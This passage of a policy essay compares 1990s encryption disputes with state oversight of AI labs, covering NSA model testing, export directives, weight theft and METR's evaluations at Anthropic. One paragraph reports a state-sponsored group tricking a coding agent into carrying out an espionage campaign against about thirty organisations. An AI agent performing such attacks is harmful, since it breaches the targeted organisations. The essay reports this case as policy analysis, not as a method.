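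Leicht's argument is convincing for models that stay on a company's computers, and Sherman's history is more relevant once people can download a model. Having few firms makes a sensible order easier to enforce, but also a mistaken or self-serving one. A programmer like Phil Zimmermann could release PGP without anyone's permission, but nobody can release a rival to Fable 5 that way without enormous resources.

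The June directive also cut off Americans because Anthropic could not identify its foreign users. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* notes that Anthropic updated its privacy terms days after the directive to allow requests for proof of identity. With reliable identity checks, the company could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users. That would spare American businesses, but it would also remove one of their main reasons to oppose the order.

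Foreign customers already risk losing access to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts when they lost Fable 5. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers where they can, and keep open-weight models in reserve. If those states follow this advice, American labs may lose business much as American cloud companies did after the Snowden leaks.

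### An agency that buys what it tests

The NSA uses the models it would test, so it has a reason to want them to be reliable. Adding a weakness that China could find would endanger the agency's own work. But purchases can also distort a supplier's choices. Juniper reportedly adopted Dual EC to keep the Defense Department as a customer.

An agency may also test a product too leniently if it needs that product. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, so the agency's testers know that a bad result could deprive their colleagues of a useful tool. The Pentagon has overlooked problems in a supplier. *From Clipper Chips to Claude* notes that the Pentagon licensed xAI's Grok in 2025 even though the system had called itself "MechaHitler", and that the Pentagon announced no review of its procedures. An agency that only defended networks would have less reason to go easy on a lab, though it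 might also know less about attacks.

*From Clipper Chips to Claude* also draws a more direct parallel between the two periods, arguing that changing a safety feature for one powerful user makes everyone less safe, whether the feature is encryption or Claude's limits. This is right about Clipper, since every device would have contained a way in for the police. It fits the Anthropic dispute poorly, because the two limits the Pentagon wanted to remove were contract terms, and removing them would not have changed the model that other customers used. The danger was in how the military might use Claude. The parallel would be closer if the government asked a lab to train a behaviour into a model that everyone uses.

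### Should the state be more involved?

The risk that model weights will be stolen is the best reason for more state involvement. Intelligence agencies can learn about a planned theft from a foreign government's communications, which a company cannot do. The public would also suffer much of the harm if a lab's security failed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that thieves could strip the safeguards from stolen weights and distribute the modified weights widely.

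In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations in an espionage campaign. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work and broke into a few of the organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign because the group was using its service, and would have had nothing to detect if the group had been running a stolen copy on its own computers.

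Withholding research seems to have worked in one case. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists led by Leo Szilard kept some nuclear results unpublished before the United States entered the Second World War. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that it would not, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The secrecy, which the physicists had started themselves, helped because the Germans made this mistake. But the delay it caused may have been far more valuable than the few years that GCHQ gained by hiding public-key cryptography.

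Leicht warns, however, that secret control tends to grow. Once officials classify the important information, an intelligence agency can argue that only it knows enough to make decisions, and nobody outside can test the claim. If the NSA sees every model first, it can delay a model by taking longer over the tests, even without a formal power to block it. The government could also use the strongest models to watch everyone else who develops AI, which would make its control hard to reverse. The encryption policies of the 1990s changed partly because people such as Blaze and Bernstein could find faults or publish code without working for the government. Fewer people could do that if the evidence were classified and the government controlled the models.

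Castro (2026) adds in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. This concern applies to the NSA's reported proposals for cryptography, but not to help with locks, staff vetting or hardware.

The objections are therefore much stronger against letting an agency control releases and research than against letting it help protect weights. Its help with protection is still risky, because an agency that designs a lab's defences learns how to get past them. Google took the same risk when it asked the NSA for help in 2010. A lab could reduce this risk by taking the agency's warnings and advice but having its own engineers run the defences.

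### Safeguards and the failures they might have prevented

| Safeguard | Past failure it could have prevented | Past failure it would have missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A civilian body with its own experts sets standards | Dual EC in NIST's standard | Crypto AG's weak machines |
| Outside assessors check the work | Clipper's 16-bit checksum | Juniper's idle second generator |
| Officials publish their criteria | The unexplained 40-bit limit | The tapping of Google's cables |
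| Courts review decisions | The secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai | Anything its victims did not know about |
| Evaluators inside companies can publish | RSA's choice of Dual EC as its default | EternalBlue, which the NSA kept to itself |

Congress tried to separate standards from intelligence work in 1987, but NIST still needed the NSA's experts and soon promised to consult them on all cryptographic matters. For the separation to work this time, CAISI would need enough skilled staff to disagree with the NSA, and the freedom to publish its disagreements. Leicht sees some hope in CAISI's recovery after it had seemed close to disappearing. He thinks a civilian agency that is good enough at its work will eventually be given a role, even when officials are worried about security.

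For outside assessment, the Federation of American Scientists suggests government-funded research centres, which have already worked on AI and cybersecurity projects. Leicht prefers the new independent evaluation organisations, which he thinks have the greatest concentration of expertise outside the AI developers. The federation also sees the centres' working relationships with the responsible agencies as an advantage, but those relationships make the centres less independent of the NSA. Certification has also missed faults before. A laboratory certified Juniper's firewall without noticing that a security feature never ran, and OpenSSL passed even though its Dual EC generator could not start. Assessors need to be free to look for problems beyond those they were asked to test for.

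Published criteria would have forced officials to defend the 40-bit limit. They would also have helped with Dual EC if they had required an explanation of where every constant came from. For AI, the easiest criteria to publish first are those for choosing trusted partners.

Courts can act quickly when someone knows enough to sue. Judge Lin suspended most of the measures against Anthropic within a month. The export directive ended after 18 days, before a court could settle much. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could survive a First Amendment challenge if Congress created it with clear procedures. A rule classifying research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

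A ban on publishing the new attacks on encryption would be hard to justify under that test, because officials and the labs have both told the public there is no immediate threat. The government would have to argue that publication would create one, which is plausible for a detailed method but less so for a general result. Congress allowed officials to classify nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act, which Mark and Scher regard as the nearest precedent, but no such law supports the NSA's reported proposals for cryptography.

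Leicht also wants better protection for whistleblowers and is interested in a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents and can demand evidence but does not regulate. Such a body could have required Juniper to explain how it generated its original Q, which the company has never done.

### METR at Anthropic

Evaluators inside the labs are the newest of these safeguards. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six staff from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

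The first results, in November, show how much that exception matters. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on it.

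METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this, but that is only modest evidence of independence, because the disagreement did not require the company to withdraw anything.

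Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But the customers of Crypto AG and RSA had nobody inside those companies who was free to publish even a partial account.

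An evaluator like METR might have asked why RSA chose a slow generator that outside experts distrusted, but Crypto AG's owners would never have let one in. At an AI lab, its usefulness against pressure from the NSA would depend on its contract. METR's published work at Anthropic concerns the risks of AI models, not the company's dealings with intelligence agencies. METR can disclose that Anthropic has removed something from a report, but a government secrecy order might forbid even that.
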